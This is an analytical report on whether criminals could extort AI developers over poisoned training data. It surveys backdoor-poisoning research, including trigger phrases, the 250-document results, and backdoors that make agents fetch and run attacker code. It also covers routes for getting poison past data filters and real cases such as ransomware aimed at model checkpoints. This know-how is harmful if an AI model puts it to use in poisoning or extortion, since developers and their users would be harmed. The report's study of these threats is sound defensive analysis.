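# Extortion of AI developers over poisoned training data: could it pay?

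## What would extortion over training data consist of?

Extortion over training data would be a cybercrime in which someone demands money from an AI developer, either by threatening to sabotage the data its models learn from or by claiming to have sabotaged it already and offering to reveal how in return for payment. "Developer" here means any organisation that trains or adapts AI models, from a frontier laboratory to a small firm that adjusts a freely downloadable model for its own customers. The crime would combine research on corrupting machine-learning systems through their training data, which goes back to at least 2008, with the existing criminal practice of demanding ransoms for computer files.

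### How developers train a model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large collection of numbers (its parameters) that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this work in stages. Developers first gather raw data, mostly from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. They then run billions or trillions of examples through the model, a stage called pretraining. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

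Large models are trained on more text than anyone could read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Much of that text comes from the open web, including personal sites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that might end up in a model's training data, as the AI company Anthropic points out.

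After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on much smaller, chosen datasets, such as medical images, model conversations or people's ratings of the model's answers. This stage takes less computing but much more human labour, which developers often buy from data suppliers, firms that collect, write or label data. A saboteur could in principle infiltrate such a supplier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of tampering with the web. Fine-tuning on new data also continues after release, because it lets a developer update a model without repeating pretraining.

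During a long training run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from any of them. For part of their work, Souly and colleagues took a published checkpoint from halfway through a model's training and continued from there on altered data, which spared them the cost of a full run. A checkpoint saved before the bad data went in is the closest thing a victim of sabotage has to a clean backup.

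### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means putting material into training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that floods people with spam mentioning a competitor's name, until their spam filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam. The competitor's real emails then go to the junk folder.

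Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they affect. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the longer survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse across the board. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning teaches it a behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. For an extortionist who wants to sell a secret, a backdoor is far better than indiscriminate damage, which is of little use because routine tests will reveal it.

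Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, built a harmless backdoor by training models to write gibberish after the keyword "SUDO" in angle brackets. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this. One such model continued the opening of a scientific paper with fluent prose about lowering patients' doses of immunosuppressant drugs, but produced random scraps of several languages when the researchers added the keyword to the same opening.

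*Gaperon* (2025) put harmless poison into the pretraining data of its own family of English and French models, to give other researchers something to practise on. It used three Latin words meant to make the model switch from English to French, and another three meant to make it switch to German. This kind of backdoor is less conspicuous than one that produces gibberish, because the output is still good prose.

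A backdoor stays hidden because its trigger is rare. NIST's glossary requires this rarity, since a trigger that turned up in normal use would degrade the model and make users suspicious. Souly and colleagues note that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor for the same reason. They also tried phrases similar to the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. A tester can therefore come close to the right phrase without detecting the backdoor. Most of what the criminal has to sell is knowledge of the phrase, which the developer lacks.

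### Four ways to make a demand

The first two schemes in the table are poisoning for ransom in the strict sense. A bluffer pretends to carry out one of them, and someone offering remediation for hire presents the demand as a service.

| Scheme | What the developer fears | What the criminal must be able to do | What he promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to poison future data | Sabotage of a coming training run or update | Get material into data that the developer will go on to use | To leave the data alone |
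| Demand to reveal poison already placed | A backdoor in a model that customers may already be using | Have placed poison that reached the model and survived training, and know the trigger | To name the trigger and the poisoned material, and to tell nobody else |
| Bluff | Sabotage that has not happened and will not | Send a plausible message | Restraint, or a secret, that he does not have to sell |
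| Remediation for hire: an offer to find or remove sabotage for a fee | A hidden fault that its own staff cannot find | Cause or invent the sabotage, or profit from its survival, while passing for a specialist | Clean data or a repaired model |

Threatening to poison future data is the easiest of the genuine schemes to start, since the criminal doesn't need to have done anything yet. But the deal would be odd, because the developer will train again next year and would be paying the criminal to hold off indefinitely. If the data comes from the open web, anyone else could still poison it after the developer paid.

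Selling information about poison already planted is much harder for the criminal. The poisoned material has to enter the developer's dataset, get past the filters and affect the model in a way that later fine-tuning does not remove. According to Anthropic, attackers have always found it harder to get documents they control into a training set at all than to produce enough of them. Small firms are particularly exposed because they usually start from a model that someone else pretrained. NIST cites research in which backdoors in such models persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the models.

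Bluffing costs almost nothing, and extortionists already do it often. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, which draws on cases handled by its incident-response business Coveware, warns that criminals exaggerate how much data they have stolen, recycle old data and impersonate other groups. It advises checking every claim forensically before it reaches the victim's leadership. I see no reason to expect people who claim to have poisoned a data set to be more honest, and in their case there may be no missing files or traces of an intruder to check.

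Remediation for hire need not involve a threat. The developer receives a warning, a quote and then an invoice, much as it might from an honest security firm. But this seller has a stake in the fault, which makes the scheme close to a protection racket.

### Ransomware has a key, and data theft has only a promise

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the owner can't open them. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) treats it as kidnapping with files in place of a hostage. The victim knows at once what has happened. If the criminals have done the encryption properly, the victim can recover the files only with the criminals' key. Sometimes that key doesn't work, and *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (UK National Crime Agency, 2024) reports numerous cases in which the ransomware group LockBit took a ransom and supplied a decryption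 tool that failed. But a victim who pays finds out quickly whether the key works.

Data-theft extortion, a demand for money not to publish stolen data, offers no such test. Criminals often add it to encryption, and some now rely on it alone. The victim pays for a promise to delete copies it cannot see, and the thief can always keep one. Before police broke into LockBit's systems in February 2024, many lawyers and incident responders advised paying because they thought the group had a strong financial motive to keep its word. But Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the group had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. The National Crime Agency also found that LockBit did not routinely delete data after payment.

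In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but it then emerged that a separate criminal group had samples of the data and the victims' names.

Most victims seem to have learned not to pay for a promise they can't verify. Coveware reports that only 15% of its clients who faced data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. But the average payment across all its cases rose 176% from the previous quarter, to about $1.9 million, mainly because of a few very large payments over stolen data. Law firms were prominent among the targets.

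An extortionist who poisons training data has two disadvantages. A backdoor is invisible, so he must first persuade the developer that there is a problem. He also has nothing equivalent to a ransomware decryption key to sell, because training has already changed the model's parameters and telling the developer the trigger does not change them back. If the model has not yet trained on the poisoned documents, a full list of them is close to a cure, because the developer can delete them. After training, the list only helps identify the problem, and the developer still has to repair the model. The developer also keeps its data, model and checkpoints throughout, whereas a ransomware victim loses the use of its files.

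A criminal's promise to leave future training data alone is like a data thief's promise to delete stolen files. The developer cannot see whether the criminal is keeping it, and might not discover a broken promise for months.

### What a lasting business needs

A single extortion demand can be profitable if one frightened victim pays. A lasting extortion business needs a believable threat, a threatened loss larger than the price, a promise worth paying for, a safe way to collect the money, and repeat customers.

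A threat is believable only if the criminal is willing as well as able to carry it out. In the bargaining model of Cartwright and colleagues, a criminal who would accept any sum rather than destroy the files can extract nothing, because the victim knows that he will settle for almost nothing. Ransomware makes it easy to follow through, since the criminal only has to leave the files locked. Similarly, a criminal who has already poisoned a model only has to leave the poison there. But one who threatens to poison future data has to do the work after the victim refuses to pay, at some risk and for no immediate reward.

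The loss must also exceed the ransom, counting only what the victim would still lose after using its cheapest alternative to paying. Cartwright and colleagues put the most a ransomware victim would rationally pay at roughly zero if it has just made a backup. But an extortionist doesn't need every victim to be vulnerable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) observes that ransomware works because some people value their data above the ransom. A developer would compare the ransom with the cost of searching its data, returning to a checkpoint or withdrawing the model for a while.

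The victim must also believe the extortionist's promise. Cartwright and colleagues show that a criminal gains nothing from being free to take the money and break his promise, because a victim who expects this will not pay. They add that where the risk of capture is low, even a small saving from cheating may be enough to ruin his chances of success. Kidnappers face the same difficulty. SIOE's *Kidnap*, a summary of a book on the hostage trade, describes it as the problem of contracting with people one cannot trust when no state will help if they cheat.

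Payment is itself dangerous. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* describes how police, thieves or rival gangs may intercept a ransom on its way to the kidnappers. An extortionist who sells a trigger phrase would find payment easier to collect, because there is no hostage to hand over and no meeting to attend. The seller of remediation could even take an ordinary bank transfer, though that would link a name and an account to the crime.

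An extortionist who expects more victims might deal honestly with the current one, because future victims will hear about it. Cartwright and colleagues cite the ransomware strain CryptoWall, which earned a good reputation for returning files. But concern for reputation only encourages honesty about things victims can observe. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, supplied the decryption tool free and announced that it had expelled the attacker. The National Crime Agency found that he had stayed on and built 127 more attacks. A poisoner who cared about his reputation would have good reason to hand over a trigger that works, since the developer can test it, but much less reason to mention a second one.

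## Has anyone tried it?

As of December 2026, there is no public report of anyone demanding money from an AI developer over poisoned training data, whether the poison was real, threatened or invented. But criminals have come close. They have written ransomware for AI models, stolen material from a data supplier and from a developer, and threatened to give stolen art to AI companies for training. Activists are openly trying to poison training data, but they don't ask for money to stop.

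| Case | Target | Demand for money | Role of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunaLock, August 2025 | A website for commissioning art | $50,000 | Threat to hand stolen art to AI companies |
| Poison Fountain, January 2026 | AI developers in general | None | Open attempt to spoil it |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A data supplier | Stolen data put up for sale | Possible theft of customers' datasets and training methods |
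| Mistral AI, May 2026 | A developer | About $25,000, from Mistral or any other buyer | Theft of code said to be used in training |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | An unnamed organisation running AI software | A ransom, with no sum in the note | Encryption of training sets and models |

### Ransomware written for AI models

Sysdig, a cloud security company, uses the name JADEPUFFER for an attacker that uses an AI agent to hack. In the first campaign, which Sysdig disclosed in early July 2026, the agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. According to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, this was the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish, although a human picked the victim and set up the servers. The agent wrote more than 600 pieces of code as it went and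 sent them through a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed in April 2025.

The first campaign was hopeless as extortion. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the victim's database server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. But it had generated the encryption key at random, displayed it once and never saved it, so the criminals almost certainly couldn't have restored the records even if the victim had paid. The Bitcoin address in the note was a well-known example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, which the language model may have repeated from its training data.

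Later that month Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reported for Sysdig that the attacker had returned to the same Langflow server with a much better tool, a ransomware program called ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 types of file, including model checkpoints and training datasets in nearly every current format. Its help text explains how to add more types, using two kinds of AI model file as the example, so whoever wrote it evidently had AI developers in mind. When the agent failed to download ENCFORGE onto the server, it wrote and corrected a series of scripts to put it on the underlying machine, and had one working in under five and a half minutes.

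ENCFORGE also fixed the mistake with the key by storing it in a form that only the attacker could unlock. In the new ransom note, the attacker offered to send payment instructions and the key within 48 hours of an email from the victim, and threatened to delete the key after seven days without one. Clark found no sign that the attacker had copied any data. The attacker's only leverage was therefore that the victim could no longer open the files, which Sysdig estimated might cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model to recreate.

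In this case, a criminal deliberately targeted models and training data and demanded money, but he didn't poison the data. Anyone who can encrypt a training set can usually alter it too, because both require permission to change the files. He could have added a few hundred poisoned documents to a dataset and offered to sell a list of them. Encryption was probably the better choice for him, since it left him with a decryption key to sell.

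### Thefts from a data supplier and a developer

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the bad versions were online for roughly 40 minutes. They collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor, valued at $10 billion when the breach happened, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

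The malicious code in the LiteLLM package stole logins. No model learned anything from it, so this was not data poisoning, although news reports often call the package "poisoned".

An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then announced that it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the gang had published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It put the rest up for auction. Most of the stolen data seems to have been recorded interviews and identity documents, but Mercor's customers worried that the thieves might also have learned how those customers select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects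 going.

The damage to Mercor's business is disputed. In July its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune that every frontier laboratory had expanded its dealings with the company since the breach, and that annualised revenue had doubled to $2 billion in four months. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) also reports his claim that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla are customers, which would include Meta. A day later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, which seems to contradict Foody's claim.

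One of Mercor's largest customers stopped work because of a theft, though nobody claimed to have altered the data Mercor produces. I expect a believable claim of sabotage would alarm customers more, since stolen methods help a competitor but don't make anyone's model misbehave. A data supplier might then pay to keep such a claim quiet, even if the developers it serves would not. But Mercor's revenue kept growing after a very public breach, and knowing this could make the next threatened supplier less willing to pay.

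The closest thing to a direct demand on a developer came in May 2026, when TeamPCP offered to sell about five gigabytes of internal code from the French company Mistral AI. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group had 450 code repositories, which it said Mistral used for training, fine-tuning and testing models, among other things. TeamPCP asked for $25,000 or a reasonable offer, invited Mistral itself to buy, and threatened to publish everything free if it found no buyer within a week. Mistral confirmed a break-in and said the intruders had briefly contaminated some of the software packages it distributes, but denied that they had reached its core code or research systems.

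So a criminal group had tampered with a developer's software, obtained code connected with training, and set a price and a deadline. It could easily have claimed to have sabotaged the training data too, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it made this claim. TeamPCP had relevant experience. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking groups' methods, reports that the group has tampered with software packages, sold leaked code and worked with ransomware and data-theft gangs.

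That is modest evidence that experienced extortionists find stolen files easier to sell than a list of poisoned documents. They can prove they have the files by publishing a sample, and if the victim refuses to pay, somebody else may buy them. The list is worth little to anyone except the developer.

### LunaLock's threat to feed art to AI companies

One ransomware group has used AI training as a threat, though against artists. Around 30 August 2025, a message appeared on Artists&Clients, a website where people commission artwork. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models*, a group calling itself LunaLock said it had stolen and encrypted all the site's data. It threatened to publish the data and submit all the artwork to AI companies for training unless the owners paid. It also urged the site's users to press the owners to pay.

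The ransomware group LunaLock demanded at least $50,000 in cryptocurrency. In *LunaLock ransomware hits artists/clients with AI training threat*, Çelebi (2025) reported that the security researcher Tammy Harper had identified this as the first known case of a ransomware group using AI training to pressure a victim. It was unclear how the group meant to get the art to AI companies. It might simply have left the files in an open database for the companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to find.

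Have I Been Pwned's *Artists&Clients Data Breach* (2025), an entry in a public register of stolen accounts, records that the data later leaked, including about 95,000 email addresses. This suggests the owners didn't pay, but doesn't prove it, because thieves sometimes leak data even after victims pay. There is no public evidence that any developer trained on the art.

LunaLock's scheme reverses the one this report is about. The artists were the ones with something to lose, and the AI companies would have unknowingly received genuine art. The group also added the AI threat to two ordinary ones, encryption and publication, so the case is little evidence of whether the AI threat would have worked alone. Still, by 2025 at least one criminal group had noticed that people will worry about what goes into a training set. Leaving files where crawlers will find them is also roughly how someone would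 try to poison data from the open web.

### Activists who poison data for nothing

The people most openly committed to data poisoning are not seeking money. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. On its website, the project says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which its members regard as a threat to humanity. An anonymous insider claimed that the members work for major US AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

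If that is true, some of them may know a good deal about how developers filter their data. But it was unclear at the launch whether many websites would join in, or whether developers could easily remove the faulty code.

Others have joined the cause or come to it independently. Artists already had software that subtly alters their images to disrupt models trained on them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit forum about data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers.

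AdNews also reports that misinformation groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. This is a weak example of data poisoning, because AI search summaries generally draw on web pages retrieved when the user asks the question. A false page can therefore lead to a false summary without any model having trained on it.

Activists of this kind could credibly threaten sabotage, but they would be very bad at extortion. Poison Fountain's members want the damage for its own sake, so a developer has little reason to doubt that they will go on supplying bad data, and no reason to expect that paying them would end it. Even if one organiser took money to stop, the other members could carry on, and every website that had copied the material could keep serving it.

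They also have no secret to sell, because the faulty code is meant to make models worse in general and the project advertises what it is doing.

A criminal who has poisoned nothing could still use the movement. He could point to news coverage of Poison Fountain to make his story plausible, or claim to be one of its reported insiders. Developers that train on web data must now expect some deliberate sabotage, so finding bad documents would not alone show that the person demanding money had put them there.

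### What the absence of cases shows

Victims of extortion often say as little as they can. Mercor confirmed that it had suffered a breach, but its spokesperson did not answer specific questions from Fortune about the claims by Lapsus$. Mercor also did not immediately reply to questions from The Record (*Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*). Artists&Clients had made no official statement several days after LunaLock's message appeared. Sysdig described both JADEPUFFER campaigns in detail without naming the victim.

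A developer facing a demand over poisoned data would have even more reason to keep quiet, because announcing the demand could make customers distrust the model even if the criminal was bluffing. The developer would also find it easier to keep the matter private. Mercor's breach exposed personal information, and within days a contractor's lawsuit had put some of the details into court filings. Poisoned documents need not expose anybody's passport or bank details, so there may be no outsiders with a reason to sue or a right to know.

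Criminals also have reasons to keep quiet. ZeroFox, writing about AI agents in ransomware, warns that the most capable groups have the strongest incentive to hide their tools, and that a lack of talk about such tools on criminal forums doesn't mean nobody has them. But it treats the absence of ready-made attack kits from the criminal markets it watches as a real finding. That distinction seems sensible, because anyone selling a kit has to tell buyers it exists. By the same reasoning, one person who emails one developer about poisoned data could easily escape notice, but a gang that recruits partners and approaches dozens of companies would struggle to.

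How many attempts the lack of public cases can rule out depends on how often attempts become public. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all stay hidden is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in ten, five attempts would all stay hidden 59% of the time, but 30 attempts would do so only about 4% of the time. If *p* is one in fifty, even 150 attempts would all stay hidden about 5% of the time.

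Nobody knows the value of *p* for this crime. The attempts also wouldn't be fully independent, because several victims might get the same advice from the same law firm. Still, a handful of quiet attempts could easily have produced no public cases, while hundreds probably would have produced some, unless victims and criminals are both exceptionally discreet.

An early case may be more likely than an ordinary ransom demand to become public, partly because security companies like to be first to describe a new kind of attack. The press reported Harper's observation about LunaLock within a week of the message, and Sysdig published its account of ENCFORGE within weeks of the attacker's return. The first people to try a new method may also be careless. ZeroFox expects early attacks by autonomous AI agents to come mainly from inexperienced criminals, whose mistakes make them easier for researchers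 to find.

The lack of reported cases is weakest as evidence about low-effort bluffs. If a stranger sends a vague email claiming to have poisoned a model, the security team may delete it and tell nobody, so such messages could already be common without the public knowing.

Profitable methods of extortion also tend to spread. In late 2019, a ransomware group called Maze pioneered combining encryption with threats to publish stolen data. By the end of 2020, according to ZeroFox, at least 15 families of ransomware had used this method in roughly 1,200 incidents. No comparable wave of demands over training data has followed the 250-document experiments of 2025. But the comparison is a little unfair, because data thieves' crimes are easy to count when they publish the files of victims who refuse to pay. A poisoner could name a developer that refused, but if he published the trigger to prove his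 claim, he would give away what he was trying to sell.

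## How much damage can poisoned data do to a model?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. This doesn't establish how much damage a criminal could do, because the backdoor made the models write gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data.

Poisoning could hurt a developer in three ways. The model could become worse at everything, it could misbehave when its input contains a trigger, or customers could stop trusting it after hearing that it was poisoned, even if it wasn't.

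### A model that is worse at everything

Most research on poisoning language models concerns backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much a model's ordinary performance suffers. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupt, then compared each pair's perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a higher number means a worse model. If ε is the corrupt share of the data, the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

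Δ ≈ C ε^a

C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest mathematical account, a is 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers. They explain this by rare but informative examples in the training data. Their explanation allows exponents below 2, which would make small amounts of poison more harmful than the simplest account predicts.

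Even so, this kind of damage takes a lot of poisoned data. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 filtered and deduplicated 252.6 billion web documents down to 9.7 billion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). To corrupt 0.1% of what remained, an attacker would have to get nearly 10 million documents past the filters.

Poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data might not noticeably lower its test scores. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned that share to plant backdoors in models with 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A stranger who threatens to ruin a large model outright is therefore probably bluffing, unless he has access to the developer's systems.

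### The 250-document experiments

Planting a hidden behaviour takes far less poison. Souly and colleagues measured the amount needed by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's pretraining data. Larger models got more clean text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They trained each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times to allow for chance.

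To test the gibberish backdoor, the team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The percentage of poisoned data hardly mattered in these experiments, although earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. One possible reason the percentage mattered so little is that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

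Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also tested fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. The hidden behaviour in these tests was more serious, because the trigger made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

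However, the backdoor slowly became less reliable when the team went on training the language-switching model on clean data alone. The rate of fading varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had only three cases and drew no conclusion about the cause.

### What those experiments left out

These experiments leave out most of the difficulties an extortionist would face. The pretraining tests used simple behaviours that do little harm. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger for gibberish on websites to make models useless when they read those pages, which would be a nuisance but not a disaster. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. The fine-tuning tests did get models to ignore such rules, but the poison went in at the end, so no later training could weaken it.

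Souly and colleagues also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives everything a developer normally does to a model afterwards. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from publishing a document to misbehaviour in a finished product. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

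### Whether poison survives later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model and train it on people's preferences between answers. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Any of these stages, together called post-training, might weaken a backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data to produce one of four behaviours. Three of these measurably survived fine-tuning and preference training: writing gibberish, stating falsehoods and revealing private instructions. The fourth, ignoring safety rules, survived less well.

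Hu and colleagues tested an attack much closer to what a criminal would want. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then trained each one on clean data to be an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled, which could let him steal or destroy the user's files.

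With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training. With one type of trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for another type. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command. Larger models were more vulnerable, as the more effective trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 51.9% of prompts for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

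Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more effective, but Hu and colleagues argue that a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times.

However, 0.1% of the data in this experiment is roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. They tested only the less effective trigger at this level, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run at 0.1%. They trained only one model with so little poison, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that a few hundred documents would not reliably plant a harmful action like this one. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data.

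Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that post-training removed most of the effect of a different kind of poison. This poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data shifted this preference by 19 percentage points, and fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the shift to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

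So larger models lost more of the poison in one experiment and kept more of it in the other. This may be because a preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning adjusts, whereas clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the model's response. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest model, but neither team could afford to train one close to frontier size.

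### Poison from a data supplier

A dishonest contractor who writes training examples can poison a model without relying on a web crawler to find his work, but the next stage of training may undo the effect. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned some of the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful questions, so that it would answer them when a certain phrase appeared. Poisoning 2% of these examples, or 90 out of 4,500, made the phrase work more than 90% of the time. When they then trained the models on clean preference data, the success rate fell almost to zero.

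The backdoor was still in the model but inactive. With one common training method, Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the refusal examples and at most 1% of the preference data to get close to 100% success. When they poisoned the preference data alone, they needed to poison 2% of it. With another method, poisoning 5% of the preference data had little effect by itself but worked when combined with poisoned fine-tuning data.

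A contractor who can alter only one of these datasets may therefore achieve nothing. The danger is greater if the same supplier provides both, or if a small developer fine-tunes an open model and releases it without further training that could suppress the backdoor. The experiments used simulated pipelines, though, and did not test whether a supplier's own quality checks would catch the bad examples.

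### Getting material into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that, for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two public datasets with hundreds of millions of captioned images. The datasets listed web addresses from which each user downloaded the pictures. Some of the addresses belonged to domain names that had lapsed, so anyone who bought the names could have supplied different pictures. In a test on their own copy of one dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

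The researchers also studied Wikipedia, which developers normally download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any that is on the page when it is taken. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real number lower. They also looked for signs that anyone had exploited lapsed domains in two of the image datasets and found none.

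Since then, some of these weaknesses have become harder to exploit. The maintainers of six image datasets added digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed, and Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia about its snapshots. But three large datasets published after the team's first announcement had none. Checking fingerprints also excludes pictures with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a developer that required a match would lose most of the data.

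Developers now also use language models to filter web text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on English and Chinese, describes blocking known malicious sites and then scoring every document for qualities including factual accuracy, coherence and safety. Outsiders can read about such filters but can't see how their own documents would score.

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) argues that an attacker's costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of data he has to compromise, because he must maintain accounts and avoid moderators. The finding that 250 documents can be enough means he has to compromise much less data, but it doesn't make each document easier to get into the training data.

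### What the attacker does not know

Someone who publishes poison on the open web rarely learns what became of it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages, using archived pages so that they didn't have to post anything on real sites. They took a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Software that extracts text from web pages preserved 71.9% of the comments they planted in these copies. The filters used for Olmo 3 then kept 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

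0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Even on a page that accepts comments, a comment has only about a 4% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

But 250 comments contain much less poison than 250 documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because crawlers leave them out of the text they extract.

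The odds that poisoned text gets through filtering also vary from one developer to another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected text from Poison Fountain, the activist project, and ran it through the published filters of three training datasets. One set of filters kept 50.8% of the text and another kept 0.1%. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would need a crawler to collect about 500 with the first set and 250,000 with the second, and he may not know which kind of filter his target uses.

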